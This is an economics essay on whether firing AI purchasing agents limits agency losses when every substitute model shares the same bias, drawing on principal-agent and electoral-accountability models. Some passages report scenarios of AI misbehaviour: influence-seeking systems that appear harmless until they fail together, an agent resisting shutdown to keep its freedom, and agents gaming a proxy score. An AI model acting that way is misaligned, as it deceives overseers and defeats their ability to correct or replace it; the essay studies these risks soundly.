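# Replacing an AI agent when every available substitute behaves the same way

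## What does firing an AI agent mean?

In economics, an agent is someone who does work on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that hands over the work and bears the result. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave the classic definition of the relationship as a contract under which the principal engages another person to perform some service and delegates some decision-making authority to them. Managers are agents of shareholders in this sense, and a clerk who orders a company's supplies is an agent of the company. Because the agent has some discretion and the principal cannot watch everything, the agent's choices tend to differ from the ones the principal would have made.

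Some of these agents are now software. OpenAI released its first, Operator, in January 2025; it could order groceries and book flights through a web browser. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model (a system that learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) plus tools that let it break a large task into steps, store and look up information, and operate other software. In law, an agent has to be a person or an organisation with legal capacity, which software is not. The economic theory covers more cases, and Kolt applies it to AI agents directly.

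Suppose a manufacturer hands its purchasing to AI agents. When a plant needs cartons, an agent collects quotes, compares them and places the order. After a year, the finance department notices that a handful of suppliers get far more of the orders than their prices or deliveries justify. The agents spent $10.4 million on goods the firm could have bought for as little as $10 million. The extra $400,000 is the agency loss, which Seven Pillars Institute's *Agency Theory* defines as the difference between the best possible outcome for the principal and the consequences of the agent's actions.

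Jensen and Meckling's closest term is "residual loss", which they count as one part of agency costs. The other parts are what the principal spends on monitoring and what the agent may spend to guarantee its own good conduct, which they call bonding. If the manufacturer spends $60,000 on auditors and the loss falls to $250,000, its agency costs are $310,000. That is $90,000 less than before, but Jensen and Meckling thought it was generally impossible to reduce agency costs to zero.

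A firm can dismiss a bad human buyer, which limits the losses the buyer can cause if a successor would do better or if fear of dismissal improves the buyer's conduct. How much does dismissal limit those losses when every AI agent the firm could hire instead was trained similarly and favours the same suppliers?

### Two ways in which dismissal helps

Much of the theory of dismissal comes from the study of elections, where voters are the principal and the politician can lose the job. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (2012) calls one party accountable to another if the first is understood to act on behalf of the second, and the second can reward or sanction the first for how it does so. Fearon's examples include employees and their employers. Fearon also distinguishes between using this power to select good types and using it to sanction poor performance.

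The selection effect is the gain from getting a better-behaved replacement. If the manufacturer swaps an agent that overpays by 4% for one that overpays by 1%, it saves $300,000 a year, minus the cost of switching. The firm can gain this way even if the outgoing agent never changed its behavior, but it needs candidates that differ from one another and some way to tell which are better.

The deterrence effect is the gain from agents behaving better to keep their positions. The firm can get this gain without ever dismissing an agent, but the agent's conduct must respond to the prospect of dismissal, and the threat must be credible, meaning that the firm would still want to carry it out when the time came.

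*Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) puts both effects into one model. A politician in office has a type, high or low, and chooses how much effort to make. The voter sees neither, only a result that depends on type, effort and luck. The voter then keeps the politician or brings in a challenger for a second and final term. Since no election follows that term, whoever holds office makes the least effort possible, so the voter cares only about type when choosing. The voter keeps the incumbent if the first-term result makes the incumbent more likely than the challenger to be the high type. Effort in the first term improves that result, and so improves the politician's chance of being kept.

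The two effects can also conflict. In the model this happens when effort and type are substitutes, meaning that extra effort narrows the gap between what a high type and a low type produce. Strong deterrence then makes the results less informative, so the voter selects less well. If effort and type are complements, extra effort widens the gap and the conflict disappears. The manufacturer could have a similar problem if it audits every order over $5,000 and all its agents take the lowest quote on those orders. It would then learn very little from the audited orders about which agent to trust with the small ones.

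Whether deterrence works on AI agents is disputed. Kolt lists termination among the standard ways to enforce an agent's duties, alongside legal penalties and informal sanctions such as damage to reputation, and notes that all of them deter by making the agent worse off if it breaches a duty. But AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom. Kolt thinks designing them to value these things could backfire, because an agent that values its own freedom has a reason to resist being shut down.

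Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, are more hopeful. They argue that AI agents already pursue goals, and that a competent agent will refrain from harmful conduct if the sanction sets its goal back on balance, whether or not it is conscious. Part of the disagreement may be about which agents each has in mind. Arbel and colleagues are looking ahead to long-running agents with little supervision, while a purchasing agent that exists for the twenty minutes it takes to order cartons has little future to protect. (The company that sells the model does have one, and it may feel a threat that the software does not.)

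### Where a model's dispositions come from

A disposition is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. Consistently favouring the same few suppliers, regardless of which plant sends the request or how it is worded, is probably enough to show a disposition, while a single overpriced order is not.

A model's dispositions build up in stages. In the first and largest stage of training, the developer (the company that trains the model) has it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, after each attempt. The result is the base model. If the collection happened to contain a lot of praise for certain suppliers, the base model could already associate their names with reliability.

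Next comes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data or tasks. The developer may show the model examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and adjusts its weights towards whatever scored well. Fine-tuning can introduce a bias that nobody intended. For example, if the scoring rewarded orders that went through quickly, suppliers with simple ordering pages would gain an advantage unrelated to price.

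The last part of the agent is its standing instructions, which the firm writes and the model receives before each task. The agent may also keep notes from earlier work. Both affect what the agent does without changing the model's weights.

Developers do try to shape dispositions on purpose. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses the document in training. They write that a given version could still turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and that even narrow training often has broad effects. In their example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does the person no good, might pick up the more general trait of protecting itself at the expense of the person it is meant to help. Arbel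 and colleagues make the broader point that an AI's goals emerge from so many inputs, from the first stage of training to the user's latest request, that no human fully controls or observes the mix.

This makes the manufacturer's problem unusual in agency law. When a human buyer favours a supplier, people suspect a kickback, and the common law forbids agents to profit personally from deals they make for the principal. An AI agent with the same preference has probably taken nothing, so an auditor may find no kickback behind the firm's $400,000 loss. Kolt sees only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest, and thinks the problem is often incompetence rather than disloyalty.

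### Why a thousand copies are closer to one employee

A firm can run as many copies of a model as it is willing to pay for. The manufacturer might have a thousand working at once, each on its own order and all running on the same weights.

In a purchasing department of a thousand people, one clerk may favour a certain carton maker and another its rival, so much of the bias cancels out across the department. If the firm catches one clerk playing favourites, it learns something about that clerk but not much about the rest. Copies of a single AI model share the same biases, so their errors add up, and a bias that appears reliably in one copy is very likely present in all of them. If the firm shuts down one copy and starts another, the replacement will have no memory of the first copy's work but will very likely have the same bias.

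The comparison is imperfect. The blog post *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) points out that different instances of a model have separate contexts and do not share memory, and that many exist only briefly, to carry out a subtask without any information about where it fits. The copy that orders cartons has no record of what the copy that orders pallets has just done. In one respect, then, the thousand copies are worse than a single clerk, who might notice that most of the month's money had gone to one supplier.

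Arbel and colleagues treat how to count AI agents as an open legal problem. They imagine a user who accepts a Claude app's offer to speed up a slow home internet connection. The Claude agent launches seventeen copies of itself, which work alongside AI systems from several other companies. Are the Claudes one agent or eighteen? They note that copies may have identical or conflicting goals, depending on their tasks and memories. The right way to count probably depends on the purpose. The manufacturer has to count instances to find out who placed a particular order, but it does better to count models when predicting how its purchasing will go next month.

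### Four things that "firing" can mean

In agency law, a principal ends the relationship by revoking the agent's authority. When the agent is a human buyer, the buyer leaves, taking their habits with them, and someone else takes over the job. The same decision about an AI agent can lead to four quite different steps.

| What the firm does | What changes | Can dispositions change? |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts the same model | The contents of its current session | No |
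| Moves to another version from the same developer | The fine-tuning, and sometimes the base model | Yes, within one developer's aims and methods |
| Retrains the model | The weights, starting from the existing ones | Yes, though not always as intended |
| Moves to another developer | The base model, the fine-tuning and the people in charge of both | Yes, if the new training led somewhere different |

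If a supplier's glowing brochure got into an agent's session and has biased every comparison since, restarting the agent removes it. Better instructions can help too and, like restarting, they leave the weights unchanged. Telling the agent to compare at least five quotes might recover a good part of the $400,000. But as Kolt stresses, instructions never cover every contingency, and the agent still has its old tendency in the cases they miss.

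Switching to a new version is a deeper change. The developer may have fine-tuned the same base model differently or trained a new one from scratch, and in either case the tilt may be gone. But much can carry over. Askell and colleagues wrote a single constitution for all of Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, with exceptions only for some specialised ones, so a customer who moves between these models gets another model trained towards much the same character. That is welcome if the character is sound, but a flaw in the constitution, or in how the developer trains towards it, could persist across versions.

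Retraining has no real counterpart among human employees. A manager can send a clerk on a course but cannot adjust the clerk's habits directly, whereas the developer (or the firm, if it has the necessary access) can fine-tune a model on a few thousand examples of well-placed orders. This counts as a kind of firing because the model that overpaid no longer does the buying. Its replacement is still built from the same base model, though, and the warning about narrow training applies. A firm that trains a model to avoid three particular suppliers may end up with one that tends to avoid every large supplier, including the cheap ones.

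Moving to another developer comes closest to hiring a different person, because the manufacturer leaves behind both the old weights and the people who decided what a good answer looked like. It is the most promising of the four steps for the selection effect, but it is usually laborious, since the manufacturer has to test the new model and connect it to its ordering systems. The new model may also behave like the old one, because different developers may have trained their models on the same data. If it favours the same carton makers, the manufacturer has paid for the move and still loses $400,000 a year.

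## How does a possible replacement limit what a bad agent can cost?

The manufacturer can accept its $400,000 loss or pay to replace the agents, and it will normally replace them if the loss is large enough. Jensen and Meckling thought competition from other potential managers kept agency costs down by limiting how far the current manager could stray from what the owners want. Agency costs rise with the cost of replacing that manager. They will be relatively small if the job needs little knowledge of the particular firm, performance is easy to judge and a search is cheap.

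### When dismissal is worth the trouble

Assume that the firm is going to use some AI agent for its purchasing, so that going back to human buyers is not an option. It will keep the agent it has as long as

L(incumbent) ≤ E[L(replacement)] + k

Here L is the agency loss over the firm's planning period, and E[L(replacement)] is the expected loss under a new agent, averaged over the agents the firm might get. The replacement cost, k, is the total cost of switching, including testing, integration and lost time. The right-hand side is the largest loss an agent can cause before replacing it becomes worthwhile.

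Suppose a typical replacement would overpay by 1%, or $100,000 a year, and switching costs $150,000. Over one year, replacing the current agent saves money only if that agent costs the firm more than $250,000. It costs $400,000, so the firm would save $150,000 by replacing it. If the firm expects to keep the new agent for two years, the switching cost is spread over both, and the limit falls to $175,000 a year.

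If the replacement would do exactly what the incumbent does, the condition becomes L ≤ L + k, which is true for any loss. An agent that costs $400,000 stays because replacing it would raise the total to $550,000. An agent that costs $1 million also stays, because replacing it would raise the total to $1.15 million. The possibility of replacement therefore no longer limits the loss, even if k is only a few dollars.

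Uniformly poor replacements are less of a problem than replacements whose losses rise with the incumbent's. If every replacement overpaid by 4% regardless of what the incumbent did, the firm would still dismiss an agent that cost it more than $550,000. That limit is high, but it disappears only when the two losses rise together.

Competition between firms does not necessarily restore the limit. Jensen and Meckling rejected the common claim that competitive markets eliminate agency costs. They argued that a firm will not go out of business if its rivals' agency costs are at least as large. If the manufacturer's competitors buy their cartons through similar agents, they are overpaying too.

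The condition also depends on how large principals believe k is. Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, fitted a model of company boards to the rate at which they force out chief executives. To match that rate, the average board had to behave as if a replacement cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this to the entrenchment of chief executives rather than to a real cost to shareholders, and estimates that shareholder value would rise by 3% without entrenchment. An AI agent has no personal ties to the board, but employees who have built their routines around it may exaggerate k in much the same way.

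Banks and Sundaram (1998), in *Optimal Retention in Principal/Agent Models*, studied a principal whose only means of influence is the choice of whom to keep. The principal cannot commit to a rule in advance, so any threat of dismissal has to be credible. They found equilibria with a cut-off, in which the principal keeps an agent only if the results exceed a critical level. Agents who survive the cut are more productive on average than untried ones, thanks to the selection effect. (Banks and Sundaram also found that agents of a given type produce less when theirs is the only type, which bears on whether the threat of dismissal can still deter.)

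### Candidates that are partly alike

Most real candidates are probably related but not identical, and a simple model covers these cases. Each candidate has a bad trait, such as a preference for expensive suppliers, with probability p. With probability ρ, all the candidates share one draw, so either all of them have the trait or none does. With probability 1 − ρ, each candidate gets an independent draw. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses the same approach to describe errors that AI agents share when they work together.

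In this model ρ is also the correlation between any two candidates. Each candidate is bad with probability p, whichever kind of draw takes place. The chance that two given candidates are both bad is

P(both bad) = ρp + (1 − ρ)p²

If the candidates were independent, the joint probability would be p². The actual joint probability differs from p² by the covariance, ρp(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by each candidate's variance, p(1 − p), gives the correlation ρ.

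Now suppose the firm has found out that its current agent is bad. Dividing the chance that both are bad by p gives the chance that the replacement is bad too, which is ρ + (1 − ρ)p. The chance that the replacement is good is therefore (1 − ρ)(1 − p). If a bad agent does harm D and a good one does none, the expected gain from dismissal is

(1 − ρ)(1 − p)D

and dismissal pays if this is more than k. The table works this out for p = 0.2 and k = 15. The middle columns assume that D = 100, and the last column gives the harm at which dismissal breaks even, k / ((1 − ρ)(1 − p)).

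| ρ | Chance that the replacement is bad too | Gain before paying k | Gain after paying k | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 80 | 65 | 18.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 40 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.8125 | 0.85 | 15 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 8 | −7 | 187.5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | −15 | None |

Dismissing the agent is no longer worthwhile once ρ exceeds 0.8125. The last column shows the limit, which is the most a bad agent can cost before the firm acts. A correlation of 0.5 only doubles the limit compared with independence, but a correlation of 0.9 makes it ten times as high, and 0.99 makes it a hundred times as high, at 1,875.

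Very large harms change the picture. For any ρ below 1, there is some harm big enough to justify a switch. If a bad agent could do damage of 10,000, the firm should try a replacement even at ρ = 0.99, because a 0.8% chance of getting a good one is worth 80 and costs 15. (It might still want to look for something better than a 0.8% chance.)

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a rough idea of how high ρ can be in practice. It reports a correlation of 0.916 between the failures of two instances of one model, and a lower correlation when a different model was substituted. These figures describe failures on particular tasks, and the correlation between lasting dispositions may be different.

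### Trying one replacement after another

If a firm has five candidates and each is independently bad with probability 0.2, the chance that all five are bad is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about one in 3,000. At ρ = 0.5, the chance rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.00032, or about 0.10. Adding more candidates would hardly lower it, because it can't fall below ρp, which is 0.1 here.

Engineers know this problem from backup systems. A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, explains that redundancy cannot make total failure less likely than a failure with a common cause. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies a standard engineering model of such failures to AI agents that audit one another. By its formula, the opinions of n agents with correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions. At ρ = 0.5, five agents are equivalent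 to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more agents never raises that number above two.

The odds are worse for a firm that already knows its incumbent is bad. At ρ = 0.5, the chance that the other four candidates are also all bad is about 0.5, compared with 0.0016 if the candidates were independent.

A failed replacement also lowers the value of trying again. At ρ = 0.5, the first dismissal brings an expected gain of 40, well above the cost k = 15. If the second agent is also bad, it becomes more likely that the candidates shared one draw, and the chance that a third is bad rises from 0.60 to about 0.87. The expected gain from another switch falls to about 13, which is less than k, so the firm should stop and keep a bad agent. If the candidates were independent, the third would still have an 80% chance of being good, and the firm should keep trying.

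The effect of correlated errors is easy to underestimate. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes running several AI agents on the same step and taking the majority answer, with a target of 3.4 errors per million. It concludes that eleven agents, each wrong 5% of the time, could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. But at that correlation, the paper's own formula gives an error rate of almost 5%, nearly the same as a single agent's.

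The results for one replacement depend on fewer assumptions than the results for five. For a given p, the correlation determines the chance that two candidates are both bad, so the gains in the table hold however the similarity arises. The chance that five are all bad also depends on the pattern of similarity. In the beta-binomial, a standard model, the share of bad candidates is uncertain, and candidates are independent once that share is fixed. With the same p and the same correlation of 0.5, the chance that all five are bad is about 0.06 in this model instead of 0.10, but that is still almost 200 times the chance under independence.

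More data may not settle which pattern is right. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that a reliability guarantee based on the wrong model of dependence can get worse as data accumulate, because it converges on the wrong number.

### Are agency losses small anyway?

Losing the limit on the harm an agent can do matters less if agents rarely do much harm. In 2019, a dispute began over whether economics gives reason to expect this of AI agents.

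*What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways that AI could go badly wrong without a sudden takeover by one powerful system. In the first, AI makes people much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and society drifts away from what it wanted, such as less crime. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. They make themselves useful and look harmless for as long as that helps them, until the world could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together.

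The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that these fears did not fit the large literature on agency. Hanson distinguished two kinds of cost, agency rents and agency failure. Agency rents are what agents earn beyond what it would take to hire them, and they arise because principals and rival agents cannot see everything an agent knows and does. Agency failure is much the same as agency loss, and it can occur whether or not the agent gains anything. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet typically find that both costs are limited and modest. Hanson asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to help run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that more capable candidates would leave the child worse off.

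Hanson also listed conditions that make agency relationships harder, including when agents are more unique or can coordinate more easily. A firm whose candidate AI agents all favour the same carton makers depends on that shared disposition as much as it would on a single irreplaceable buyer, even though any copy can take over from any other. Similar agents can also coordinate more easily, because they can all send their orders to the same place without communicating. Hanson's list therefore gives some reason to expect larger losses when the candidates are alike. The young monarch's position would be weaker too, since dismissing a bad adviser would only bring in another with the same fault.

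Coordination can also raise the cost of replacement. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (Tenev, 2025) models a manager whose workers are supposed to check a new technology before using it. The manager can replace a few failed workers cheaply, but each further replacement costs more as the nearby qualified people run out. Above some number of failures the manager won't replace anyone, so workers skip checks they would have done if only a few of them could fail at once. Tenev calls this a "too many to fail" problem. It may be milder with software, since a vendor can often supply the thousandth copy of a model as easily as the first. But a firm that has to move every ordering system in the same week will probably pay more than one that can move them one at a time.

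In 2020 the researchers Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano whether the scenario implied extremely high agency rents. He did not think so. In his view, ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer. People would still be better off in absolute terms unless there was conflict, but they would lose part of their share of influence over the future. The rents would be spread among many different aims if AI systems differ widely, but could together serve similar aims if the systems are alike. Christiano also thought things would probably go badly if people could not select against influence-seeking systems, and a high ρ would be one reason they could not.

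Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature was consistent with AI agents earning some rents but could not establish how large these would be or what the agents would do with them. The models in this literature describe specific relationships, and small changes in their assumptions can change the results. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out harmful actions the principal did not anticipate.

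Hanson answered that people could make this complaint about any theory in any field. That reply is fair when the complaint is about assumptions in general, but less fair when someone can name the assumption and show which direction it shifts the result. In the model above, the limit is 18.75, but it disappears when the candidates become identical.

Carlier and Davidson see one way AI might make agency easier. Software is easy to copy, so AI agents might compete more fiercely than people do, and a principal could in theory auction the job and pick the agent with the smallest incentive problem. *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents* (Biais and Landier, 2013) shows how poor substitutes weaken this kind of competition. In its model, older managers are imperfect substitutes for younger ones, so the younger ones can use more opaque methods and collect larger rents. Copies of an AI model are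 excellent substitutes in this sense. But an auction finds a better-behaved agent only if the bidders behave differently, and copying a model only adds bidders that behave the same way.

In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai asked why competition would leave agents with any rents, since they could underbid one another until none were left. Carlier and Davidson agreed that rents were not inevitable and corrected their wording, but thought that eliminating them would require near-perfect competition, which hardly ever exists.

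Suppose Wei Dai's competition did exist, and two vendors sold identical purchasing agents. Each agent costs $50,000 a year to run, and both vendors charge $120,000. Competition could push the price down to about $50,000, which would save the manufacturer $70,000 in rents. The other $400,000 is an agency loss that has gone to carton makers, so neither vendor can give it back by cutting its price. A vendor that removed the bias could charge much more for its agent, which is a reason to doubt that ρ will stay at 1 if customers can see the problem.

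*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes a different kind of market discipline that does not depend on dismissal. In its model, identical firms hand computing capacity to AI agents that value both the firm's profit and a "proxy score", an apparent achievement such as passing a test without solving the intended problem. When agents everywhere divert capacity to the score, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

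This discipline can work even when all the agents are alike, but shared risk weakens it. Pinter assumes that more diversion raises the chance of a common loss, and that such a loss cuts profits but leaves the proxy score intact. Useful work then becomes less attractive to the agents, and the economy may settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with fairly low diversion. This is weak evidence because the values are the models' guesses. The mechanism also requires agents that care about profit to some degree. A purchasing agent that mistakes an expensive supplier for a reliable one isn't weighing profit against anything, so a change in wages would give it no reason to buy elsewhere.

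## Can the threat deter when every replacement is identical?

If every candidate behaves like the manufacturer's current agent, replacing that agent has no selection effect. The threat of replacement can still deter, because an agent with something to lose has the same reason to behave well however its successor would behave. Political scientists have studied this case since the 1980s by considering voters who can remove a politician but can never get a better one.

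### Politicians who are all the same

*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) models a voter with an endless supply of identical politicians. In each period, the politician in office privately learns how productive effort will be, then decides how much effort to make. The voter sees only the result, effort multiplied by productivity, so a poor result could mean laziness or bad luck. The voter then re-elects the politician or brings in another. Each period in office gives the politician a fixed benefit minus the disutility of the effort.

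The voter's only tool is a performance standard. Suppose the standard is a result of 10. If each unit of effort produces half a unit of result, the politician needs 20 units of effort to meet it. If each unit produces only a quarter, the politician needs 40. A politician who thinks staying in office is worth 25 units of effort will put in 20 to meet the standard, but will make no effort and lose office if it takes 40. So the voter gets useful work much of the time from politicians who would all do nothing if their jobs were safe.

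Ferejohn concluded that the voter should apply the same standard in every period. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found an error in his derivation, which treats each period's standard as affecting only that period's result. But a strict standard in the fifth period also makes office less valuable in the first four, because the politician is less likely to stay in office after the fifth. The voter therefore does better to start with a strict standard and relax it over time. In the case that Gieczewski and Li solve completely, the chance of re-election rises from 50% in the first period to 62% in the second and 66% in the third, and levels off at about 68%. Under Ferejohn's solution, it stays at 50%.

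*Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2023) describes a similar pattern. First-term politicians work hardest and are among the most likely to lose office, and both their effort and this risk tend to fall the longer they serve. If this carries over to purchasing, the manufacturer should be strictest with a new agent and use the prospect of an easier time later as part of the reward.

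### How much the threat can deter

Suppose an agent values its post at W per period, and values anything it will get one period later at a fraction δ of what it would be worth now. Dismissal costs it δW in the next period, δ²W in the one after that, and so on, which adds up to δW/(1 − δ). If the firm catches a misbehaving agent with probability q and dismisses every agent it catches, the agent behaves as long as

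qδW/(1 − δ) ≥ g

where g is the agent's gain from misbehaving for one period. With W = 10 and δ = 0.9, the future that the agent would lose is worth 90. If q = 0.5, the expected loss is 45, so the threat deters any misconduct that would gain the agent 45 or less.

| Value of the post (W) | Weight on the next period (δ) | Chance of getting caught (q) | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 |
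| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 495 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

This condition does not include the correlation ρ or anything else about the replacement. It depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent with δ = 0.99 will resist a temptation 99 times as large as an agent with δ = 0.5 will.

The threat is weaker if the firm sometimes dismisses well-behaved agents by mistake. Suppose it does so 10% of the time, perhaps because it blames them for a jump in carton prices. The post is then worth less, because an agent can lose it despite behaving well, and good behaviour lowers the chance of dismissal from 50% to only 10%. The largest gain from misbehaving that the threat can deter falls from 45 to about 19.

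Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, derived a similar condition for identical workers. If everyone can find work at the same wage, a worker fired for shirking can start at another firm the next day and loses nothing. To give workers something to lose, a firm pays more than the going wage. But every firm has the same reason to do this, so wages rise everywhere, firms hire fewer people, and some workers can't find jobs. Those who have jobs then avoid shirking because they could be fired and end up unemployed.

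In their model, the lowest wage that prevents shirking is

w = w̄ + e + (e/q)(b/u + r)

Here w̄ is unemployment benefit, e is the worker's dislike of effort measured in units of pay, q is the rate at which firms catch shirkers, b is the rate at which workers leave for other reasons, u is the unemployment rate and r is the interest rate. Suppose that w̄ = 0, e = 1, q = 0.5, b = 0.1 and r = 0.05. To deter shirking, firms then have to pay 3.1 when unemployment is 10%, 5.1 when it is 5% and 21.1 when it is 1%. The required wage rises without limit as unemployment approaches zero.

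AI vendors could have the same problem. In the last section's example, two vendors each charged $120,000 a year for an agent that cost $50,000 to run. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the threat of losing that $70,000 annual profit would deter a vendor from misconduct worth up to $315,000. If competition pushes the price down to $50,000, the vendor has no profit to lose. A vendor would also have little to fear if it could find another customer as soon as the manufacturer left, as might happen if two firms dismissed their vendors on the same day and each hired the other's.

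Similarity also weakens deterrence by removing the stigma of dismissal. When all workers are identical, the next employer learns nothing about a worker from the fact that they were fired. Shapiro and Stiglitz called this their strongest assumption. They noted that if workers differed, the damage to a worker's reputation could discourage shirking even with full employment. Likewise, a vendor loses little reputation when a customer finds faults in its model that all its rivals' models share.

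### Would the firm carry out the threat?

Suppose the manufacturer announces that it will dismiss any agent that overpays, and then catches one. The next agent will be identical, so dismissal would only add the $150,000 switching cost to the firm's losses. An agent that can work this out has no reason to take the threat seriously.

The problem doesn't arise in Ferejohn's model, where replacement is free. As Gieczewski and Li explain, the voter never loses by enforcing the standard, because the poor result is in the past, the next politician is the same, and later politicians don't react to whether the voter enforced it. Any standard is therefore credible, but only because the voter is indifferent. If replacing a politician cost the voter even a few dollars, the voter would be better off keeping one who failed.

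The threat can become credible again if later agents' behaviour depends on whether the firm carries it out. If letting one offence pass would lead every later agent to overpay by $400,000 a year, carrying out the threat would recover its $150,000 cost in under five months. But later agents would have to find out what the firm had done and expect it to do the same again. They might instead expect leniency whatever the firm had done. Dismissing one agent would then not change how the next behaves, so the firm would be lenient, as the agents expected.

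Identical agents can also behave differently because they are in different positions. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models voters who replace a politician only if they expect enough extra effort from a newcomer to outweigh the cost of the change. Replacement can be worthwhile even when all politicians are of the same type, because a politician who has failed and expects to lose office at the next opportunity has no reason to keep working, while a newcomer with a clean record does.

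This would help the manufacturer only if an agent it had caught knew about its record and behaved worse because of it. A purchasing agent that has no memory of earlier orders would probably go on exactly as before, so the firm would gain nothing by replacing it with a fresh copy.

### When the candidates differ slightly

A voter who is indifferent between two politicians can follow any rule, including a purely punitive one. Fearon is usually read as arguing that voters can no longer do this once politicians differ, because voters who look ahead will choose whichever candidate they expect to be better, whatever they said earlier about punishing poor results.

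Suppose the manufacturer's current agent overpays by 4% and its only rival by 4.1%. The firm has promised to dismiss any agent it catches favouring a supplier, and it catches the current one. Even if switching were free, the rival would cost the firm another $10,000 a year, so the firm has a reason to break its promise. Nearly identical candidates can therefore be worse than perfectly identical ones, because a small difference undermines the threat while adding little to the value of choosing the better agent.

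*A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability* (Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu, 2019) argues that selection and punishment are compatible if politicians differ in whether they need an incentive to work. In its model, good governors always make a high effort, and bad ones do so only when it helps them keep office. A poor result makes it more likely that the governor is bad, so a voter who cares only about getting a better governor will dismiss the current one, and that dismissal also punishes low effort.

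In a model estimated from the approval ratings of US governors in states with a two-term limit, about 52% of governors were good. The chance of a second term led 27% of the bad ones to make a high effort in their first term, which raised the share of all governors making a high effort by 13 percentage points. Voters' welfare was 4.2% higher than under a one-term limit, and about two-thirds of that gain came from deterrence.

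Deterrence can evidently be worth more than selection, even where selection is possible. But in the model, deterrence works because the candidates differ. If every governor were bad, voters would learn nothing about a governor's type from a poor result, and those who wanted a better type would have no reason to dismiss anyone. The reply answers Fearon's objection, but it doesn't help a firm whose candidates are all the same.

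The estimates also suggest that catching misconduct more often may not be enough. If voters could see effort perfectly, the share of bad governors who made a high effort would rise only to 42%, because elections also depend on things other than performance. Similarly, a purchasing agent would have less reason to care about its record if it expected the firm to choose its software for unrelated reasons, such as a discount on another product.

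### What a few good agents would change

Kartik and colleagues show how much can depend on whether some candidates are good. Each politician in their model is either a good type, who always works, or an opportunist, who values office but dislikes effort. Types are independent, and the supply of politicians is endless. Voters see noisy signs of performance, and each voter cares only about the current period. A period of effort is worth 1 to the voter, and the cost of replacing a politician is less than both the chance that a newcomer is good and the chance that a newcomer is an opportunist.

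The results depend on whether the threat of replacement could keep opportunists working in every period if there were no good types and replacement were free. In the simplest case, each period ends in a pass or a fail, and this signal matches the politician's effort with probability p. If effort costs a fraction κ of what a period in office is worth, the threat is strong enough when

δ ≥ κ / (p − (1 − p)(1 − κ))

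When effort costs half the value of office, a politician will work in every period only if δ is at least 0.59 when the signal is right 90% of the time, or at least 0.8 when it is right 75% of the time. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, even a perfectly patient politician will shirk in some periods.

When the condition holds, the game has at least two equilibria, which are sets of strategies that nobody gains by departing from alone. In one, every politician always works. In another, opportunists keep coming into office and shirking, however long the game goes on. Voters in this second equilibrium sometimes replace a politician whose record is better than average, because they expect an opportunist with such a record to shirk more than a newcomer would. Which equilibrium a society ends up in depends on what people expect of one another. Ashworth and colleagues likewise found that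 societies with the same institutions could differ in how hard their politicians work.

When the condition fails, no equilibrium has everyone always working. But in every equilibrium, a good politician eventually takes office and stays permanently. Opportunists shirk often enough that voters can identify them from their records and replace them. Each good politician has some chance of building a reputation so strong that voters never want a change, and after enough replacements, one does. In these conditions, a threat of replacement too weak to discipline everyone still leads to a good result through selection.

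This long-run guarantee does not hold if all the candidates are opportunists. A strong enough threat can still make them work, but there is always an equilibrium in which they never do. If the threat is too weak, they do not settle into steady work in any equilibrium. Banks and Sundaram similarly find that agents of a given type produce less when theirs is the only type.

The threat of replacement can fail when candidates are correlated, even if some might be good. Kartik and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier model by Roger Myerson, in which opportunistic politicians always shirk and voters never replace them, because replacement costs too much relative to the chance of finding a good politician. In the last section's numerical example, replacing an agent cost 15% of the harm a bad one could do, and at ρ = 0.9 a bad agent's replacement had only an 8% chance of being good.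 A firm in that position would probably keep the bad agent, as Myerson's voters do.

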